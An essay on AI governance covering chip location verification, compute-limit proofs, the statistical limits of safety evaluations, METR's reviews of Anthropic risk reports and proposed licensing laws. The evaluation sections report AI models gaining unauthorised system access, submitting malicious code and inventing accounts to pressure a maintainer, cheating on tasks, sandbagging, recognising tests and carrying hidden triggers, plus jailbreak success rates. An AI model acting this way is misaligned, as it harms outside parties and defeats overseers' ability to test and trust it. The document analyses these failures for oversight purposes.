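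Software can estimate a chip's location from how quickly the chip replies to a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a system in which a trusted server at a known location contacts the chip, which sends back a signed reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing would need more than 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, so it couldn't pass as a chip in Malaysia.

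Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that people can easily route location signals through other computers. This is a weak objection to a timing check with signed replies, because rerouting only adds delay. To cheat, someone would have to steal the chip's key and put it in a device near the server. Hoefer argues more convincingly that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, since a chip in Singapore might be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China.

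Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that timing checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, and that Nvidia supports attestation only on its two newest generations of chips. It also warns that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

Congress is close to requiring some kind of check. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed it in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who used to design chips, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could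 do the tracking.

A proposed US measure would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track or inventory advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last legislator whose approval was needed agreed in early December to add the measure to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law.

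This requirement could prove weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March version gives the department up to a year to act and lets it choose periodic audits instead of location checks. An owner who knows when auditors are coming can move smuggled chips out of the building before they arrive.

Foster plans to go further in 2027 by introducing a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. This is the closest American legislators have come to the permission in the training example. But Foster had already told Reuters in May 2025 about a similar plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

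### Confirming a limit without sharing secrets

Rival governments might use the same hardware to check each other's promises. Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each wants evidence that the other is complying, but doesn't want to reveal its own training methods or exact number of operations. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Tegmark and Omohundro include such proofs among the things a provable contract could check.

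Here is one way it could work. Each chip counts the operations it performs for a training run. If its count is m, it picks a secret random number r and publishes a signed value:

C = gᵐ · hʳ

The public values g and h belong to a number system in which it is easy to calculate C but practically impossible to work back to m. C therefore hides the count. It also commits the country to that count, because nobody can feasibly find a different m that gives the same C.

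Now suppose two chips have counts m₁ and m₂. Multiplying their published values gives:

C₁ · C₂ = g^(m₁+m₂) · h^(r₁+r₂)

This value hides the sum of the counts in the same way. The country can combine the values from all its chips and prove that the hidden total is below 10²⁶. Its rival checks the signatures and the proof, and learns only that the total is within the limit.

In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processors could instead add up the counts and sign a statement that the total is below the limit. Either way, the rival has to trust each chip's count. In principle, a country could remove the need for this trust with a zero-knowledge proof of the whole training computation, but with current methods, producing the proof would take far more computing than the training itself.

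The proof also doesn't cover a secret data centre full of unregistered chips. Petrie and colleagues propose to find such data centres by monitoring the factories that make advanced chips and registering every powerful chip, with help from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Nuclear inspectors also have to check promises between rivals who keep secrets from each other. Physicists have designed ways to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing how it works, which is similar in purpose to proving that a total is below a limit without revealing the total. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are physical goods that only a few specialised plants can make, so inspectors could plausibly keep track of most of them.

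The comparison is weaker for detecting what the chips are doing. Weapons-grade uranium at an undeclared site is strong evidence of a violation, but an AI chip in an ordinary data centre is not, because a chip training a forbidden model looks much like one processing customers' questions. FlexHEGs therefore need a processor that observes the computation. A trained model can also be copied in minutes, so finding a violation late may be of little use.

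Verification doesn't have to catch every violation, as long as it makes cheating unattractive. Petrie and colleagues report a simple model of this. An agreement is stable in their model if three conditions hold:

- Inspectors detect cheating early enough that the cheat has at most a 75% chance of winning the race.
- Both sides think that developing AI without coordination carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
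- Neither side values winning at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

A rough calculation shows why these numbers are consistent. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or causing a catastrophe is worth 0, cheating is worth about 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.01, so a government would be almost indifferent between keeping the agreement and cheating. If it valued winning twice as much as a balance of power, cheating would be worth 1.35 and the agreement would probably fail. Better hardware can therefore make an agreement more stable, but it can't compensate for leaders who see little danger or badly want to win.

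### Who controls the rules?

Whoever controls a system that can stop dangerous training runs could also use it to stop a political opponent's. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule. They also suggest using the devices only to verify claims, not to enforce rules, and argue that this would give governments no coercive power they don't already have. This seems too optimistic, because a government that can demand a signed record of every computation can monitor people much more easily. Limiting verification to narrow questions, such as whether a total is below a limit, would reduce the danger.

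The compulsory updates create another risk. Petrie and colleagues separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But if chips stop working without an update every three months, whoever signs the updates can disable the chips by withholding one. Someone who stole the signing keys might be able to do more damage.

TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. China would have even more reason to distrust a chip that needs permission to run, so Petrie and colleagues want an open-source design that every party can inspect.

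### Old chips and better algorithms

Chips already sold don't have guarantee processors, and many will keep working for years. People could also combine consumer graphics cards, and countries with their own chip factories could make unrestricted chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEGs could govern only the most computing-intensive AI. Even for that AI, the controls would take effect only as new chips replaced old ones.

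Better algorithms would weaken a limit on computing even if every chip obeyed it. Suppose researchers halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. A run of 10²⁵ operations could then produce a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ three years earlier. A regulator could halve the limit each year to keep up, but the limit would eventually apply to ordinary businesses and then to home computers.

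Omohundro shares this concern, and writes in a comment on Ammann's essay that controlling powerful AI would be simpler if it needed trillion-dollar data centres, but that even models small enough to run on phones may be able to cause harm. Locks on data-centre chips could give people more time to verify the infrastructure that such models might attack, but they wouldn't stop someone from running a dangerous model on a phone.

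## What capability evaluations can show, and what they cannot

A chip that runs only approved programs enforces a decision that someone has already made. Companies today rely mostly on tests of an AI model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI agree that these tests find real dangers, but they argue that a good result is weak evidence that no danger remains. Statistics support this argument for failures that are very rare or deliberately hidden.

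### How companies use evaluations

A capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which a developer considers stronger safeguards necessary. Suppose a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Testers give the model tasks that such a project would involve, sometimes with its safeguards switched off so that refusals don't hide what it can do. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Red-teamers then look for ways around the filters.

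Evaluation tasks can be informative even when they are much easier than making a weapon. A model that can't troubleshoot a routine laboratory procedure probably can't guide an amateur through a difficult one. Passing the routine task doesn't show that the model could, because it may still lack other skills the project needs. These tests are therefore most reassuring when models fail them, which happens less often as models improve.

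*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the third version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, setting out the threats it has considered, its evidence and its safeguards. Senior executives and the board can veto big advances in capability. The policy calls for a strong argument about risk and leaves many of the details flexible. Mowshowitz concludes that it depends on trusting Anthropic, which can change the policy at any time.

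Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was less confident in that rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models now score so highly on them that the tests can't distinguish a model just above the threshold from one far beyond it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too.

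OpenAI described its mix of methods in December, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). It uses fixed tests for known problems, monitors models in real use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour that the other two miss.

The leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, wrote to the prime minister on 30 November. They warned that developers still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that outsiders often can't check whether they stay within those limits (Inc. Russia, 2026).

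### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with no failures, we set this chance to 5%. Then pn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, the same rule used earlier for errors in a world model.

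To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, testers therefore need about 3 million clean trials. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. A million clean miles supports that bound with only 63% confidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure.

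One failure in n tests raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Developers will usually fix the fault, but the repaired system is a new one, so strictly speaking its test count starts again at zero. AI companies release new models every few months, so they seldom have time to build a long test record for any of them.

A chatbot that does well in testing may still fail many times in use. If red-teamers send 10,000 dangerous requests and the model handles all of them properly, its failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 0.03%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10 million similar requests a year would produce about 3,000 harmful answers.

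These calculations also assume that testers notice every failure. If they notice a share s of failures, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so a grader that misses half of them doubles the number of trials required. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss failures. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had overlooked a group of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

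### Why AI breaks the assumptions

The formula works for a machine whose trials are independent and which is used under the same conditions as in the test, but AI models don't meet either requirement very well.

Many tests are variations on a few situations. The security company Gray Swan measures how often models cheat to get a better score on a task. According to Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. The difference between the two models is large enough to be informative, but the 0.8% is a poor guide to how Astra will behave in a new kind of situation, however many times Gray Swan repeated each scenario. Even if a model never cheated in 25 independently chosen scenarios, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of scenarios in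 which it cheats would be about 11%.

Attackers make matters worse because they don't choose inputs at random. Gray Swan also tested attacks that put instructions into a prompt to change a model's behaviour. These succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, one of the lowest rates. At that rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the method with others. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT in detail for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

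People may also use a system in ways that the tests didn't cover. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by the journalist Caroline Ryan, summarises an Anthropic research post about this. According to the post, people extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. A test with one message per conversation can't detect this, however many conversations it includes.

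Sometimes the safeguards that testers examined aren't running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for a large set of conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) considers this more serious than anything else in the August report. Test results for the filters could not apply to those conversations.

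Random testing is very unlikely to find a hidden trigger. Suppose a saboteur trains a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain string of 12 letters. There are about 95,000 trillion such strings, so a tester who tries a billion of them at random has roughly a one in 100 million chance of finding the right one. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on triggers that are cryptographically hard to detect, so more sophisticated searches may not help much either.

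### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. More trials don't solve the problem, because they only add evidence about how the model behaves in tests.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000 but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Out of 10,000 tests, only the 100 or so that it doesn't recognise can reveal the misbehaviour, and there is a 90% chance that it behaves well in all of those too. The testers would then report a failure rate below 0.03%, although the true rate in use is 0.1%.

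In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI later replayed the scenario with several models and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They could be safer, or they could be better at spotting the test, and we can't tell which from the attack rate alone.

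Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI found that models which reason more about how they are being assessed followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, possibly because a model that thinks a situation is artificial sees no reason to be careful. That would be dangerous if the situation were real. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

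A model could also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. This would undermine capability thresholds, since a model that appears weak won't trigger stronger safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an AI grader check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging. Even if the grader found none, that would only show that the rate is probably below 0.3%, and only for sandbagging the grader could recognise. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz objects that the check relies on a model revealing its intentions in its visible reasoning, which a model skilled at deception might not do.

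Developers can make tests more realistic and watch models in real use, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

With so much room for error, a company's conclusion about its own model needs an outside check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's conclusions have been more reliable than the evidence the company gave for them.

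In the August report, Anthropic said the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low, up from "very low" in February. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined that claim for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

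Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

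Of the reasons a model might be safe, limited ability is the most likely to stop being true. If models are safe because they can't do much harm, each new model's abilities have to be assessed again, and those abilities are getting harder to measure.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) similarly found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had much better access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and an evaluation system is supposed to make it easy to tell whether they had.

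Four METR researchers had better access during a study for which they spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about material they can't see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access depends on company policy and that the arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners.

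A proof certificate would avoid part of this problem, since readers could check it themselves. But they would still need to see the world model and the specification, which a company might also want to keep secret.

### The case for testing

Evaluators can reply that their methods work on the AI systems people already use. AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the danger of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Since nobody has a sound world model or a formal definition of safety for such agents, a government that accepted only proofs as evidence would know almost nothing about them.

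Testing can also reveal failures that nobody thought to rule out. AISI found that Mythos 5 had invented people to badger a volunteer programmer. An engineer writing a specification in 2025 probably wouldn't have thought to forbid this, but AISI could still recognize it as wrong. Engineers can then add the new failure to their specifications, so the people who write proofs depend on testers too.

Repeated tests can show that safeguards are improving, but not that they are good enough. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work will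 deter a casual user but not a determined group.

Some researchers think steady improvement of this kind may be enough. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. In January, even Dalrymple cut an estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment.

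I find the argument for learning from mistakes persuasive as long as people notice the mistakes and can survive them. METR doubts whether Anthropic would detect a higher risk, so mistakes may go unnoticed. Surviving them grows less certain as models become able to do serious damage in a single incident.

### Combining tests, arguments and proofs

In a safety case, developers break the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and support each with whatever evidence suits it, so they don't have to rely on one kind. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call for safety cases that use tests, theory or both.

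The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report is close to a published example. In it, Anthropic makes eight claims to argue that the risk is low. These include claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour, that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from more limited kinds of misalignment, and that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

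Anthropic supports the claim about unknown misalignment with four further arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the models in question, and direct assessments of their behaviour. Anthropic considers each argument weaker than the overall claim, which is reasonable if the arguments would fail for different reasons. But a model that was very good at hiding its goals might cause several of them to fail at once, and evade the safeguards as well. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its overall argument, that the models may have stronger covert abilities and more awareness of being evaluated than it believes.

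How much testing a good argument can save also depends on whether failures share causes. Suppose two filters check every request, and each misses at most one dangerous request in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same dangerous request at most once in a million. Testers can support each filter's figure with about 3,000 trials without a miss, so they need about 6,000 trials in total, instead of the 3 million needed to test the pair directly. Each filter's bound holds with 95% confidence, so the bound for the pair holds with at least 90%. Safety engineers have long combined failure rates this way in diagrams called fault trees.

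However, if both filters use the same language model, they may miss the same cleverly worded requests, and the combined rate could be as high as one in 1,000. To check independence by testing alone, we would have to look for requests that get past both filters, which would again take 3 million trials. Engineers need some other reason to believe that the filters fail independently, such as a difference in how they work.

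Proofs work best for claims about ordinary software. One example is the claim that a model can't reach the internet during a test, which turned out to be false in Anthropic's four incidents. Engineers could prove that the network software forwards messages only to addresses on an approved list. Attestation could then confirm that the test machine is running that software with the right list, and a practical test could check for a forgotten cable or wireless connection. None of this would show what the model would do if it got out, so the safety case would still rely on tests of the model's behaviour and of the monitors that watch it.

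One successful attempt establishes that a model can break into a certain kind of system, but even a thousand failed attempts don't rule it out. An evaluation can therefore justify a demand for stronger containment, and engineers can use the details of the attack to decide which software to formally verify first.

Tests can occasionally also provide the safety guarantee. If a pump controller does the same job every day and nobody is trying to deceive it, a few million trials without a failure might support a bound on its failure rate that a regulator would accept. When testing reveals a dangerous capability in a general-purpose language model, the response is currently more filters, monitoring and tests, because nobody can yet produce the guarantee that is needed.

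## Licensing: making developers show safety before they build or deploy

Evidence about a powerful AI model is usually inconclusive, so the default rule matters a lot. In most countries, a developer may release a model unless the government can show that it is dangerous. Under licensing, the developer must instead show that the model is safe enough before releasing it or, in some proposals, before training it.

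METR's October review of Anthropic shows why the burden of proof matters. The reviewers thought the risk from misaligned models was probably low, but found the evidence far from adequate to rule misalignment out. If the government had to prove danger, it could not do so on this evidence, and the models would stay in use. If Anthropic had to prove safety with high confidence, it would also fail, and the models would be withdrawn.

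Dalrymple and colleagues want the burden of proof to fall on developers above some threshold of risk or capability, and they want the evidence to justify high confidence. These demands are separate, because a law could require every developer to hold a licence but grant one to any applicant without checking the evidence.

### How drugs, aircraft and reactors win approval

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more data, until doctors abroad linked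 it to severe birth defects. Since 1962 manufacturers have needed the FDA's explicit approval and have also had to show that the drug works.

The evidence for a drug comes from trials. Suppose 3,000 patients take one and none has a certain serious reaction. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident that the rate of that reaction is below one in 1,000. If ten million people take the drug, as many as 10,000 could have the reaction. The FDA accepts this kind of uncertainty because the drug also helps people, and because doctors can report problems and the manufacturer can withdraw it.

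Aircraft regulators are stricter, requiring that a failure that would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually interpret as less than one in a billion per flight hour. Confirming that rate by testing would take about three billion flight hours, which is impractical, so manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. For software, they follow a standard for writing, reviewing and testing code instead of assigning a failure probability. A supplement to that standard lets them replace some of the tests with formal proofs.

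These calculations also depend on a model of the world. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a faulty flight-control command within a few seconds. Two aircraft crashed when their crews could not do so, killing 346 people.

The American nuclear regulator requires an applicant to show that a reactor would survive a list of specified accidents. For new designs it also requires a probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the chains of failures that could melt the core and adds up their probabilities. The usual benchmark is a total below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Commercial reactors worldwide have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Only one of the five was American, so this isn't a direct test of the benchmark. But three were at Fukushima,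 where one tsunami disabled most of the backup systems at once, and assessments can easily underestimate such shared causes.

| Product | Main evidence | Limit on risk | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Trials on patients | No fixed number; benefits must outweigh risks | None |
| Airliners | Calculations from parts, plus tests | One in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures | Optional, for software |
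| American reactors | Accident analysis and probabilistic risk assessment | Benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for core damage | Not required |

Putting the burden of showing safety on developers has plenty of precedent, and setting a numerical limit has some, but none of these industries has to supply a machine-checked proof. Aircraft and nuclear engineers also have decades of data on how often valves and pumps fail, and nobody has comparable data on the parts of a language model. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged methods for assessing general-purpose AI too immature for good quantitative risk analysis.

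Dalrymple and colleagues cite a bridge collapse rate of about a quarter in the 1870s and under 0.4% per decade more recently, which suggests that better theory can make much stricter standards possible. The modern figure matches its source, a 2014 thesis by Wesley Cook, who estimated that between 87 and 222 American bridges collapse each year, with 128 as the best estimate. Out of about 600,000 bridges, that is about 0.2% per decade at the best estimate and 0.37% at the upper end.

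The figure for the 1870s is much rougher because it comes from David McCullough's popular history of the Brooklyn Bridge, not an engineering survey. Even if it is several times too high, bridges have become far safer. Theory was only one of the causes. Steel also replaced iron, states began to license engineers, and the federal government introduced regular inspections after a bridge collapse in 1967 killed 46 people.

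### What each proposal would accept as evidence

Tegmark and Omohundro propose the strictest standard, a formal proof. They compare their scheme to drug approval, but with automatic enforcement, because the law would require all powerful hardware to be provably compliant. They expect the scheme to draw investment into AI safety, as the FDA's rules do for clinical trials.

The comparison with drug approval is a loose one. A drug company presents trial results rather than a mathematical proof, and experts weigh the drug's benefits against its side effects. A proof checker can't make that judgment, so people would have to settle every such trade-off in advance and write it into the specification.

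In *Make AI Safe or Make Safe AI?* (2024), Stuart Russell proposes starting with a few red lines. Developers would have to show with high confidence that their systems won't do plainly unacceptable things, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons. If a developer replies that nobody knows how to show this, Russell takes that as a reason not to deploy the system. The list avoids the need to define harm in general, but some items are much easier to formalise than others. Engineers can specify which computers a program may contact, but they would struggle to specify what counts as helping with a weapon, because the same chemistry lesson might help a student or a terrorist.

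In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes basing the evidence required on whether an AI is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The developer of a system strong in one of these might need an approved safety case, depending on its use. The developer of a system strong in two would have to register the training run and, before deployment, submit independent audits and a safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level.

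Aguirre defines AGI as a system that is strong in all three. The developer would need approval for a safety and security plan before training it, and the safety case would then have to guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. Aguirre would prohibit systems above a cap on computing power until countries agreed to lift it. The strictest requirements would apply to the most dangerous systems, but those are also the systems for which developers are least able to supply a guarantee. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as "strong", and a developer would have an incentive to argue that its coding agent isn't very general.

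In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators set thresholds for certain risks and that developers present a case that their activities stay below them. Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro, they would accept many kinds of evidence. Some of it is technical, covering a model's behaviour, internal workings and training. The rest is about the company, including its information security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency. This is much closer to what developers can provide today, but it is hard to turn into a number. Good security surely reduces the chance that someone steals a model, but nobody has a formula for turning an inspector's report into a probability, so the regulator would be comparing its threshold with an expert's estimate.

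*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an influential earlier paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, recommended less demanding measures: risk assessments before deployment, outside scrutiny, and monitoring afterwards. It discussed licences as one way to enforce such standards. Legislators have so far adopted more of its reporting requirements than of its ideas on licensing.

### What the law requires in late 2026

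The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring approval, though developers approve most AI systems themselves. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, a company has to assess its risks, test it and declare that it complies. The Act requires the tests to use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the company generally chooses them. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

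The EU's AI Act has imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this group. Developers don't need a licence before releasing these models, although the European Commission can order a company to withdraw one.

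American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and creates an oversight office. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework doesn't necessarily check whether the framework is good enough.

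Congress hasn't passed a general law on AI safety. The leading bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would license the organisations that verify AI developers, but not the developers or their models. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

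Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. The bill sets no numerical limit on that risk. Suppose experts expect a model to save 1,000 lives a year through better medicine, but estimate a 1% chance each year that it will cause an accident that kills 50,000 people. The expected loss is 500 lives a year, so on a simple reading the model passes. It would fail under a specification that capped the chance of such an accident at one in a million.

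If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which lapses after at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by finding an imminent risk again. If the company asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. So if the government does nothing, the model goes back into use, which is closer to American drug law in 1938 than to drug law today.

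Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent. In November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order a company to correct inadequate safeguards and would preserve stronger state laws, which the July version would override. By late November Trahan had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

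Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed in October, puts an even heavier burden on the government. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the department, and the companies they evaluate could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

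Other proposals do put the burden on developers. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to take part in the programme before they could release a model, which is easier than showing that the model is safe.

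Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, has proposed something much closer to a true licence. Every AI company would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe through tests in isolated government facilities, and receive federal approval, before release. The proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company".

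None of these laws or proposals demands a quantitative safety guarantee or sets a numerical limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. The numbers they contain determine which companies the law covers, how much damage counts as a catastrophe and how large the fines are.

The American government can already stop some releases without a licensing law. In June it used export controls to halt access to two Anthropic models for nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. If so, companies already need a kind of permission but don't know what they have to show to get it. A licence with published criteria might suit them better.

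### An imagined application

Suppose a country has a licensing office that accepts safety guarantees, and a developer wants to sell hospitals an AI system that adjusts drug pumps. A language model reads the patient's chart and proposes a flow rate, and a gatekeeper checks the proposal before it reaches the pump. By law, the chance that the system seriously injures anyone must be below one in 10,000 per hospital per year.

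The developer first files a description of the drugs, pumps and wards the system is for. It then files the specification, under which no patient may receive more than 10 milligrams of a certain drug per kilogram of body weight in an hour. The world model contains two assumptions about equipment: the patient's true weight is at least 90% of the bed scale's reading, and the pump delivers at most 5% more than the rate it is instructed to deliver.

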